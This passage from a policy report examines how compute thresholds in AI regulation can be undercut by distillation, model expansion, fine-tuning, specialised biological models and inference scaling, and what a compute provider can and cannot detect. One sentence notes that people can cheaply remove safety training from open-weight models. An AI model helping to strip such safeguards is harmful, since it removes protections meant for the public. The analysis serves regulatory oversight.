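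Heim doesn't think regulators have to lower thresholds at the same speed. Society may get better at handling models of a given ability, or may learn that they were less dangerous than people feared. Governments that watch the frontier also learn what smaller developers will be able to do a few years later. That helps governments prepare, but it doesn't help a provider find the smaller developer that has caught up. SB 53's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation (text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

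A developer can also save compute by building on an existing model. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for savings of up to about tenfold from distillation and similar kinds of reuse. They estimate that model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, saves 20% to 76%. With a saving of 40%, a run that would have taken 1.5 × 10^25 operations needs only 9 × 10^24 and stays below the EU's threshold.

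Fine-tuning needs even less, typically under 1% of pre-training compute according to Ansari. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, 1% would take 64 H100s about 46 days, and a cluster that size is below every capacity threshold discussed so far. Most fine-tuning doesn't add much general ability, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, but it can still make a model more dangerous. Seferis and Fist cite research showing that people can cheaply remove the safety training from an open-weight model. To a provider, this would look like an ordinary job from a small customer.

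Specialised models raise the same problem. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A customer could perform that many operations in 11 days with 256 H100s. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss some dangerous specialised models. A threshold low enough to catch them would burden the provider with too many reports on harmless customers, so they would leave these models to other safeguards.

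A model can often give better answers by working on a problem for longer or making many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. With that much extra inference, a model trained with 10^23 operations might match one trained with 10^25. In mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging rules all ignore inference, and concludes that training thresholds are useful for a first selection but not enough on their own.

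Heim wrote in April 2024 that post-training improvements were worth about 5 to 20 times more training compute. He advised regulators to leave a margin for these improvements when setting a threshold, but didn't expect them to make up for several orders of magnitude less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos's estimates go well beyond that margin, but the developer has to pay for the extra inference every time it uses the model. A company could hardly offer millions of users answers that cost 1,000 times the normal amount, though someone who needs only a few answers, for example to design one weapon, might be able to pay for them.

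*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms of training and inference compute, each with its own weight, to better estimate what a model can do. A law that counts only training operations gives the same figure for a model whether it runs on eight chips or 80,000. Current capacity caps how many copies of the model can work at once and how fast, and Heim and colleagues think this scale could matter for risk if the model is capable enough to cause harm. The serving fleet in the first table may therefore deserve attention even though it isn't used for training. To assess this risk, the provider should look at the customer's capacity across all its sites, not only in its largest network.
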